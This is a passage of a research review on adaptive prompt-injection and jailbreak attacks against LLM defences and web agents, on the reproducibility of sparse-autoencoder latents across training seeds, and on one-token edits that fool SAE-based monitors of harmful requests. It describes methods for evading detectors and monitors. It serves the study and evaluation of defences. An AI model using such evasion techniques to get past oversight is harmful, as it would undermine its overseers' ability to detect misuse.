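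Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. The Gemini results fit this conclusion well, but the GPT-5 Mini results fit it less well, since Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on that model from 75 to 47 percent. The difference could be partly luck, because the team ran one search per scenario and reports high variance between runs. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

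The static column uses one fixed template, while in the search columns a scenario counts as a defence failure if any of up to 800 queries succeeded. The study did not include a control with hundreds of different fixed texts, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the number of tries.

Contest participants and the automated search both attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69 percent, but this compares many people with a single search run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. Individual submissions seldom worked on the stronger models. On GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 to 0.3 percent succeeded with Prompt Sandwiching, about the same as without it.

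The gap between static and adaptive attack success rates (ASRs) varies between studies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the highest ASR for each defence and averaged over defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average rose from 21.7 percent under static attacks to 41.8 percent under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. They measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the selection may account for some of the increase. Their own defence kept the ASR below 10 percent against all six adaptive attacks they tried. They tested this defence themselves, as did the developers behind most of the evaluations that *The Attacker Moves Second* overturned.

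### Pop-ups that mislead web agents

Agents that operate websites look at screenshots, so an attacker can target them through what a page displays. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether defences do any better against such attacks, using malicious pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Some agents see only the screenshot and others also receive a list of page elements, but all use Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that processes images and text. A run counts as a compromise if the agent requests the attacker's file, types into a fake sign-in form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

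In the adaptive test, a language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from it. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times. Both scores are therefore rates per run, and one lucky success during the search cannot inflate the adaptive score. The table shows compromise rates for agents that receive the list of elements. The older pop-ups come from an earlier benchmark and state the malicious request openly, while the new ones look like ordinary site notices.

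| Defence | Older pop-ups (%) | New pop-ups, fixed (%) | New pop-ups, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 89.3 | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 0.0 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 0.0 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| ICD (examples in the prompt) | 36.3 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

SnapGuard, like the text-based defences, did well against fixed attacks and poorly after ten rounds of adaptation. WARD-2B failed even without adaptation. It stopped every older pop-up but almost none of the new ones, much as the spam filter trained on two attacks had most trouble with look-alike characters. Across all eleven defences for this type of agent, the mean compromise rate was 81 percent with the fixed pop-ups and 92 percent with the adapted ones, so most of the damage comes from the new kind of pop-up. Adaptation mattered more for agents that see only the screenshot,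 where compromise rose from 61 to 88 percent against DeAction and from 37 to 70 percent against ICD.

The adapted pages also transferred to agents built on other models. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs and showed them, unchanged, to agents built on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B behind the same defences. The pages compromised the agent more than 80 percent of the time in all 42 combinations of agent and defence. Testing only pages that had already worked raises these rates, but not by enough to explain them. Against SnapGuard, for example, 149 of 180 pages qualified, and they compromised the Gemma agent 91 percent of the time. Even if the other 31 had always failed, the rate over all 180 would be about 76 percent.

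Retraining WARD-2B on the new pop-ups reduced compromise to zero, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1 percent to between 39 and 77 percent, depending on the type of agent. The zero was measured on fixed pop-ups, so it is another static result.

### Defences enforced outside the model

*The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately did not retest systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that in most of the paper's scenarios an injection could not have changed what the agent did. None of the twelve defences it did retest reads the model's activations with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The results are strong evidence about defences that recognise or resist malicious text, but much weaker evidence about other designs.

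Ma and colleagues tested both groups with a more limited attacker, which had six rounds, no information about which defence was running, and no feedback except whether an injection succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0 to 28 percent. Progent and DRIFT, which restrict the actions an agent may take, ended at 7.7 and 6.4 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the undefended agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary task performance on four of the five models. Progent reduced task performance by at most 7 points.

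*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in a test of whether models keep secrets, which used nine configurations and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code that checked replies before the user saw them had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent draws, the leak rate would very probably be below 0.02 percent. However, they all came from one automated attacker, and a different one might try attacks that this one did not. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty and colleagues (2026) call their result consistent with the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to attack, but not proof of it.

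### The attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues assume a well-resourced attacker because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They think a defence that fails after a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure in the way encryption is. Defenders can object that real attackers have limited time and computing power.

Most of the searches were short, which weakens the objection to their results. Across the seven add-on defences and four models, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search failed. The web-page attacks needed no more than ten rounds. The objection applies more strongly to the attacker's access, because the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely see. In *AutoDojo*, an attacker who had six rounds and learned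 only whether each try succeeded reached a success rate of just 4.6 percent against PIGuard on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

A related reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, provided it makes attacks cost more than they are worth. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, develop this argument with the idea of a work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. They count the arithmetic operations an attack π uses before it succeeds on half of the test requests against a model M. If C(M, π) is that number, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest attack:

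$$C_{\text{floor}}(M) = \min_{\pi}\ C(M, \pi)$$

The gradient-based attack GCG needed 20 trillion operations against the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 400 trillion against the 7-billion-parameter version, a twentyfold increase. An attack that tries ready-made templates needed 8 trillion operations against the smaller model and 23 trillion against the larger. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks therefore needs less than three times as much compute against the larger model, and a developer who measured only GCG would greatly overstate how much better protected that model is.

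The attacks also take little compute in absolute terms. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request, and a template run took 9 to 18 seconds per request. The target models were small and open, and larger ones would take more compute to attack.

Safety training can make one attack harder and another easier. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reduced the attack success rate of PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, from 98 to 75 percent, but GCG's success rate rose from 36 to 67 percent. Transfer further weakens the argument that a defence helps by making attacks harder, because an attacker who can reuse a successful text has to search for it only once.

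An attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of tries, so it is hard to interpret unless the number allowed is stated. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all attack techniques within a category the same number of queries to keep its comparisons fair.

The defenders' replies support modest claims about their defences, but not a general claim that a defence prevents jailbreaks or prompt injections when a few dozen queries are enough to break it. A filter that blocks well-known prompts pasted in by users is useful even if a determined attacker gets through, and Nasr and colleagues accept this about detectors. A claim that the ASR stays below some level for a stated budget and kind of access is also justified if the defence has been tested against an adaptive attacker with that budget and access. A claim that a defence forces attackers to use more resources requires measuring the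 known attack that needs the fewest, including reused attacks.

Whether a budget is realistic depends on whether the defender can enforce it. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests can limit how often an attacker queries its chatbot. It has no such control over someone who develops an attack on a downloaded model and then puts the finished text on a web page.

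## Sparse autoencoders retrained with other seeds and sizes

Researchers who retest a defence can observe the model's behaviour directly, but to find out which concepts are active inside the model, they often rely on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is itself trained. Changing only the random seed can change the dictionary of latents it learns, so researchers need to know how much of that dictionary reappears in a second run before they rely on a single latent.

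### Matching latents

Latents have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, by reordering the encoder and the decoder in the same way, and the SAE will still compute exactly the same thing. Latent 500 in one SAE therefore has no reason to correspond to latent 500 in another, and researchers have to look for counterparts. They usually compare decoder vectors, the directions that latents contribute to the reconstruction. For a latent with decoder vector d in one SAE and a latent with decoder vector d′ in the other, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

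$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

The cosine between two latents' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then gives each latent exactly one partner, choosing the pairs that maximize the sum of the cosines. A pair counts as shared if its cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

Suppose two SAEs have four latents each, with these cosines:

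| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The best one-to-one assignment is on the diagonal, with cosines of 0.95, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.30. The share of latents that count as shared is 75 percent at a threshold of 0.6, 50 percent at 0.7 and 25 percent at 0.8. The one-to-one rule can also change the share. A3 is closest to B2, but B2 is already matched to A2. If every latent could match its nearest neighbour, A3 would also pass at 0.7 and the share would be 75 percent.

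Two latents that barely pass, with a cosine of 0.7, are about 46 degrees apart. They are far from identical but much more similar than two random directions in a 512-dimensional space, whose absolute cosine averages about 0.035.

### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Their matching rule was stricter than the one above because they also matched the encoder vectors, which determine what each latent responds to. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

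The one-to-one rule doesn't explain these low figures, because letting each latent take its nearest neighbour left the share of matched latents almost unchanged. Adding seeds reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the curve that best fits the decline in this share levels off above zero.

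Many of the unshared latents look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted fairly well where it fires (scoring 0.865 out of 1). The latent matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words. So a single SAE can miss concepts that another run on the same data finds, and a convincing label is no evidence that a latent will reappear.

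### Stable latents and shared subspaces

With only two seeds, a latent either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. If one SAE serves as the reference and N others remain, the estimate for latent i is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

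A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, which means that two of these SAEs shared about 75 percent of their latents on average. That is much higher than the 42 percent for Pythia, but these SAEs were half as wide, were trained on a different part of a different model, and had to match only in their decoder vectors.

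Stable latents contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than unstable ones do. Unstable latents fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Even then, both the reconstruction and the predictions suffered much less than when they switched off stable latents. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mention a substring in 38.9 percent of cases ("the substring 'wr' at the start of words"), compared with 11.3 percent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concern phrases and grammatical roles. These results are averages over ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about latents that matter only on rare inputs, and safety researchers are often looking for rare behaviour.

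Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents often come from a real structure that each run divides up differently. For example, if a model uses three dimensions for a group of concepts, one SAE might describe them with the three coordinate axes and another with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These directions are also perpendicular and span the same space, but the highest cosine between the two sets is 0.67, so none of the latents would count as matching at a threshold of 0.7.

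The evidence from GPT-2 is consistent with this. The decoder vectors of unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 effective dimensions of the model's 768, fewer than those of stable latents, and the main directions of the unstable group in one SAE accurately describe the unstable group in another. But a random subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would capture around 60 percent of any vector's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is unavoidable.

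A synthetic model gives a cleaner test because the true features are known. Gerasimov and colleagues built 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. True features can therefore exist even where SAEs don't recover them consistently. They note that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same origin.

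The share of stable latents was far lower in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents could still score highly.

### Width, sparsity, activation function and layer

Small dictionaries are the easiest to reproduce. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3 percent of latents, or 14 out of 15, matched across five seeds for a 15-latent SAE on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained SAEs of three widths on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Here k is the number of latents a TopK SAE keeps active.

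| Width | k | Latents matched across seeds | Share of width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5 |

The share of latents with a match falls as the SAE gets wider, but their number rises 38-fold. The widest SAE therefore gives researchers many more reproducible latents, along with nearly 15,000 that have no match. Width may not account for the whole drop to 54.5 percent, because k doubled at the same step. Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k lowers the overlap, and Gerasimov and colleagues saw the stable share on GPT-2 fall from 61.9 to 49.9 percent as k rose from 32 to 80.

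Widening a sparse autoencoder can raise or lower the share of stable latents, depending on the layer. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2 2B, the stable share fell at all three layers they tested. On Pythia-160M, it rose from 42.1 to 63.4 percent at layer 4 and fell from 51.3 to 31.6 percent at layer 7.

Stability also varies with depth. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share fell from 21.9 percent at layer 4 to 3.1 percent at layer 10. Gemma-2 showed a similar decline, but some of the Pythia SAEs didn't. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. They also raise a doubt about an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The study used a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had all started from the same seed, which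 probably contributed to the good matches.

In both studies, SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on the size of the latents are more reproducible than TopK SAEs. The results for GPT-2 layer 7, at 16,384 latents, show a trade-off between reproducibility and explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
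|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

At about the same number of active latents, the ReLU SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Poorer reconstruction can't fully explain its stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have nearly the same explained variance but still differ by 14.5 percentage points in stable latents. Longer training improves stability, but the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAE with 64 active latents levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

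### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Researchers often intervene on a latent, for example by removing it to see what changes. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match from another seed's SAE, using two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the encoder's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original latent.

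In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents. The 12 percent figure came from layer 6 of DINOv2, where 512 of 2,560 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, and 208 of those still failed. Each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, so more data might have produced better matches.

A formula for the difference between the two latents' contributions at the edited layer helps to explain the failures. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

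$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ measures how similarly the two latents fire across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible value is 1 − (cρ)², so it can be at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents at the usual threshold of c = 0.7 differ by at least 0.51, even if they fire in exactly the same places. This layer comparison, which Li added after the main tests, predicted the outcome at the output wrongly for fewer than 2 percent of pairs. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore suitable for counting related latents but too low for assuming that they are interchangeable.

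### Penalising large weights

If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, an extra constraint might make training settle on the same one more often. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. They kept the decoder vectors at length 1, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

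That share counts only live latents, and the penalty killed most latents. With k at 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Two percent of 16,384 is about 330 latents, and 35 percent of 1,699 is about 600. The number of shared latents therefore roughly doubled, or rose somewhat more, while the share rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE of that size.

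They also report that steering worked about twice as often with the penalised SAE, succeeding for 13.0 percent of latents compared with 6.3 percent for the ordinary SAE. Steering means adding a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model writes, and it succeeded if a language-model judge found the text more related to the latent's label. These rates exclude latents without a valid label, which made up none of the 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE and 115 of the 300 from the penalised one. If those 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's rate is 8.0 percent.

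Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across several training runs. After brief further training, it had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and nearly the same explained variance. This method requires several training runs instead of one.

### The model's own features, or one useful decomposition

Many researchers hope that an SAE lists the features a model actually uses. Peng and colleagues give this hope a precise form. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions no other equally economical dictionary can describe the model exactly. A smaller SAE, if its training comes close to the best possible result, should then recover the most common atoms. More precisely, it recovers atom i if

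$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common, p is how often an atom is active, m is the width of the SAE and C is a constant. Differences between seeds would mostly affect rarer features, which a wider SAE might still recover.

Several findings support this view. About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in each of five larger SAEs, with widths up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents, while the figure for principal component analysis was at most 15 percent. More common latents were more likely to persist. But the theory doesn't predict how large the shared part should be, so a match rate of 54.5 percent is only weak support. All the evidence comes from two embedding models, and Peng and colleagues leave the residual streams of language models to future work.

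Paulo and Belrose prefer to see an SAE as one of many practical ways to divide up activation space. The loss has many local optima, and different seeds reach different ones. The meaningful latents that appear in only one run fit this view well. However, the synthetic experiment shows that seeds would also be expected to disagree if true features existed and some were hard to separate. The large core of latents that is stable across seeds, which nearly disappears when the underlying model is random, is harder to explain if the choice of dictionary is mostly arbitrary.

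The evidence best supports the view that latents which fire often and reappear across retrained SAEs are good candidates for features of the model, while the rest depend on the run. Reappearance alone doesn't prove that a latent is a feature of the model, since all the SAEs have the same training objective and could share its biases.

Some claims don't depend on whether another SAE would contain the same latent. A latent that steers the model or predicts a property on new data does so regardless. Measurements over the whole dictionary, such as the share of active latents that a one-token edit replaces, don't depend on it either, and researchers can repeat them on a retrained SAE without matching latents between the two SAEs.

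To claim that the model itself represents a concept as a single unit, a researcher needs both evidence that the latent is stable and an assumption close to that of Peng and colleagues. Retraining with one extra seed is already a useful filter, because a latent with a reappearance probability of 5 percent or less will rarely have a match in the new run. A latent with a probability of 50 percent will have one half the time, so distinguishing it from a stable latent takes more runs.

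Neither view supports concluding that a model lacks a concept because its SAE has no latent for it. The concept may be too rare for a dictionary of that width to capture (Peng and colleagues), or an SAE trained with another seed may have a latent for it (Paulo and Belrose).

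## One-token changes and the concepts an autoencoder reports

Li and colleagues changed one token of the text, without retraining the SAEs, and measured how much of each SAE's list of active concepts changed. The result matters most for monitoring, where a developer might use an SAE to flag harmful requests, because a user who wants to avoid the flag can reword a prompt but has no access to the activations.

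### Two goals, two levels and a measure

An untargeted edit only has to make the list of reported concepts as different as possible from the original, while a targeted edit has to make it resemble the list for a chosen, unrelated text. For example, a targeted edit might make the list for a request about insider trading resemble the list for a question about watches. Li and colleagues tried both kinds of edit at the population level, where the goal was to change the whole list, and at the individual level, where the goal was to switch a selected latent on or off.

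At the population level, they scored each edit by the concept overlap ratio:

$$\text{overlap}(z, z') = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here z and z′ are the latent vectors of two texts, and I_k(z) is the set of the k most active latents in z. Suppose k is 5, the original text's most active latents are numbers 3, 8, 12, 20 and 41, and the edited text's are 3, 12, 57, 60 and 88. The two sets share two of their five latents, 3 and 12, so the overlap is 40 percent.

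The ratio ignores how strongly a latent fires. If latent 41 had slipped from fifth place to sixth with almost the same value, it would count as lost, just as if it had dropped to zero. Because k is fixed, every latent that enters the top k pushes another out. Two strong new concepts would lower the overlap to 60 percent in this example even if all five original latents stayed active.

For a prompt of n tokens, the researchers ran n + 1 separate attacks, one to replace each token and one to append a token at the end. They report the average result. An attacker free to choose the most damaging position would do at least as well as this average.

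The search for each edit is a version of GCG. Because the overlap ratio changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, the search follows the gradient of a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs, taken before the activation function sets most of them to zero. In each round, the search uses this gradient to pick 300 promising tokens, scores up to 200 of them by the real overlap ratio and keeps the best. Untargeted searches ran for ten rounds, so they tried at most 2,000 tokens per position, under 1 percent of a vocabulary of 250,000.

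### The texts and the results

Li and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B with five public SAEs of 16,000 to 131,000 latents. Their four datasets pair harmful requests with harmless questions, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they selected 200 pairs whose initial overlap was below 30 percent (35 percent for Gemma2-2B). They added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the SAE's latents at the last of these words, just before the model would name the topic.

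The 20 to 30 percent overlap on Gemma2-9B comes from untargeted edits to the harmful requests. In another dataset, the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept a 23.8 percent overlap with the original when "UITableView", a name from Apple's programming tools, replaced "Depot". Targeted edits nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, changing "commit" to "Ethereum" in a request for an insider trading tutorial raised its overlap with a question about analog watches from 28.7 to 57.9 percent.

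In the first version of their paper, titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) report that unrelated texts shared 30.1 percent of their top latents at layer 30 of Gemma2-9B before any edit. A text with one optimised token added shared only 14.5 percent of its top latents with the original, less than half the overlap between unrelated texts.

Results in the first version also suggest that the size of the targeted effect is uncertain. That version did not select pairs for low overlap, and replacing one token raised the overlap with the target only from about 30 percent to 40 percent on Gemma2-9B and from about 32 percent to 42 percent on Llama3-8B. Pairs that start with low overlap have more room for a large relative increase, and even a random edit would tend to bring them closer to the average. But selection cannot fully explain why the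 later version reached a higher final overlap, and the two versions used partly different texts. Selection matters much less for untargeted edits, because a text starts with 100 percent overlap with itself.

At the individual level, Li and colleagues could manipulate over 60 percent of the selected latents, and about 90 percent when the aim was to switch one off. The rates depend heavily on how they chose the latents. The first version gives them separately for two models and two datasets:

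| Basis for choosing the latents | Switched on (%) | Switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the target text | 56–64 | 82–95 |
| Activity on the original text alone | 0 | 23–34 |

The 90 percent figure therefore probably applies to latents that are active on the original and inactive on the target, so some text was already known to leave them off. The latents most active on the original were much harder to switch off, perhaps because some of them are active on almost every text. The higher rate is more relevant to a monitor, because a latent that helps detect harmful requests has to be active on harmful texts and inactive on harmless ones, and latents of this kind were the easiest to switch off.

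### Other layers and models

The table gives the first version's results at different depths for the art and science sentences. Untargeted attacks appended one token, and targeted attacks appended three.

| Model and layer | Overlap with target before (%) | Overlap with target after (%) | Overlap with original after untargeted edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, 10 | 47.2 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, 20 | 36.1 | 57.9 | 17.0 |
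| Gemma2-9B, 30 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, 40 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama3-8B, 10 | 41.7 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama3-8B, 20 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B, 30 | 21.4 | 51.8 | 6.8 |

Targeted edits reach a lower final overlap in deeper layers, but unrelated texts also overlap less there before any edit. The edits raised overlap by 18 percentage points in the shallowest layer and 23 in the deepest on Gemma, and by 16 and 30 points on Llama.

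They report highly consistent trends across the five SAEs and four datasets, so the finding carries over to other widths and to a second model family. But they tested only one SAE for each width and layer, so the success rates for individual latents might change with another seed, given the differences Gerasimov and colleagues found.

The edits transfer only partly between models. In the first version, untargeted edits made for one model cut the overlap by 41 to 45 percent when applied unchanged to the other. That is about half their effect on the original model. Targeted edits kept between half and two thirds of their effect. A fresh search succeeded on each model, so both have the weakness.

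It is harder to tell how much of the transferred effect comes from a weakness the models share, because Li and colleagues do not compare the transferred tokens with random ones. A random, out-of-place word might also cut the overlap considerably, since even a synonym cuts it by about 30 percent.

### Ordinary changes of wording

For the synonym test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text with one word replaced. The average overlap with the original ranged from 66.2 to 73.4 percent, depending on the model and SAE. Wider SAEs had slightly lower overlap, with the average falling from 73.4 to 70.9 percent on Gemma2-2B and from 71.5 to 68.7 percent on Gemma2-9B.

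Synonyms never switched off a selected latent, while optimised tokens had a 90 percent success rate, but the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest. The synonym test was untargeted, so the selected latents were those most active on the original. Optimised tokens switched off such latents in only 23 to 34 percent of attempts in the first version. The synonym figure is also an average over 50 rewrites, while the other attacks keep the best token from a search. Since the strongest latents stayed active under every synonym, the 30 percent of the list that changed must have been less active latents.

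Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested an even milder change. They put a noun into the sentence "This is a ..." and added up to five compatible adjectives before it. Typically 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the noun switched off, though one might expect an adjective only to add a few latents, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The losses were larger with more adjectives and often in deeper layers. The pattern was similar for several types of SAE and for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

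This result makes it unlikely that the instability comes only from strange tokens such as "UITableView" or from the instruction added to each text, because Bolik and colleagues used neither. They also counted only latents that became inactive, and in most SAE types a new concept can become active without making an old one inactive. TopK SAEs are an exception, because they allow only a fixed number of active latents.

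### Whether the model or the autoencoder changed

An SAE computes its latents from the model's vector h and nothing else. If an edit changes this vector to h′, the score of latent i before the activation function changes by

$$w_i \cdot (h' - h)$$

where w_i is that latent's row of the encoder matrix. In a JumpReLU SAE, an active latent switches off when this change is negative and at least as large as the margin by which its score exceeded the threshold. The list therefore cannot change unless the model's vector changes too. If the vector moves only slightly and many latents have thin margins, the SAE is fragile. If it moves a long way, the SAE may simply be reporting a large change in the model.

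Li and colleagues use linear probes to argue for the first explanation. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise one property, such as whether a request is harmful or a headline concerns business. The probes were at least 90 percent accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest increase, equal to 27 of the 600 texts, was for film reviews on Gemma2-2B. On Llama3-8B, the share did not increase for three of the four datasets.

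In the first version, GPT-4.1-mini also compared each model's summaries of a text before and after a successful attack, and judged the main topic unchanged in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 98 of 100 pairs. In one exception, an attack added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma's summary was about differential geometry.

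The two checks are good evidence that the broad topic usually survives, but much weaker evidence that the model's vector hardly moved. A linear probe measures only one direction, so h can change a great deal in other directions without affecting the probe's output. The overlap ratio responds to changes in many latents at once. A coarse measure of the model and a fine measure of the SAE would therefore probably give different results even if the model and the SAE were equally fragile.

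The edits were also optimised against the SAE's list, so the probes faced only a static test, with no attack adapted to them. Someone who searched for a token to mislead a probe might well find one. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe on the latents as on h and attack both. If the probe on the latents still recognised harmful requests after the edits, a monitor could work even though much of the list had changed. Comparing the distance between h and h′ with the distance between unrelated texts would also help.

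Changing only the SAE, while keeping the model and texts fixed, isolates the SAE's contribution more cleanly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2. They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, the number of latents that pass the cutoff, and measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents, which fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, the average rate fell from 64.5 percent at k = 32 to 49.7 percent at k = 128. It varied by only about 2 points across the widths.

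The model and the paraphrases were the same throughout, so the 15-point drop must come from the SAEs. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the cutoff. With a larger k, more latents score close to the cutoff, and a small shift in their scores can change which ones are active. In their tests, the active latents nearest the cutoff became inactive after a paraphrase in 94.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it. This fits the synonym results, where the strongest latents also stayed active.

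Bolik and colleagues found signs that changes in the list of reported concepts also partly reflect changes in the model's own vectors. They ranked the members of categories such as birds by how many latents each shared with the category word, and again by the cosine similarity of the model's vectors. The two rankings agreed better with each other than the latent-based ranking did with human judgements of which members are typical.

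Together, these results show that SAEs add instability of their own, but not how much of the 70 to 80 percent change under optimised tokens comes from the SAEs.

### Changed meanings and unread positions

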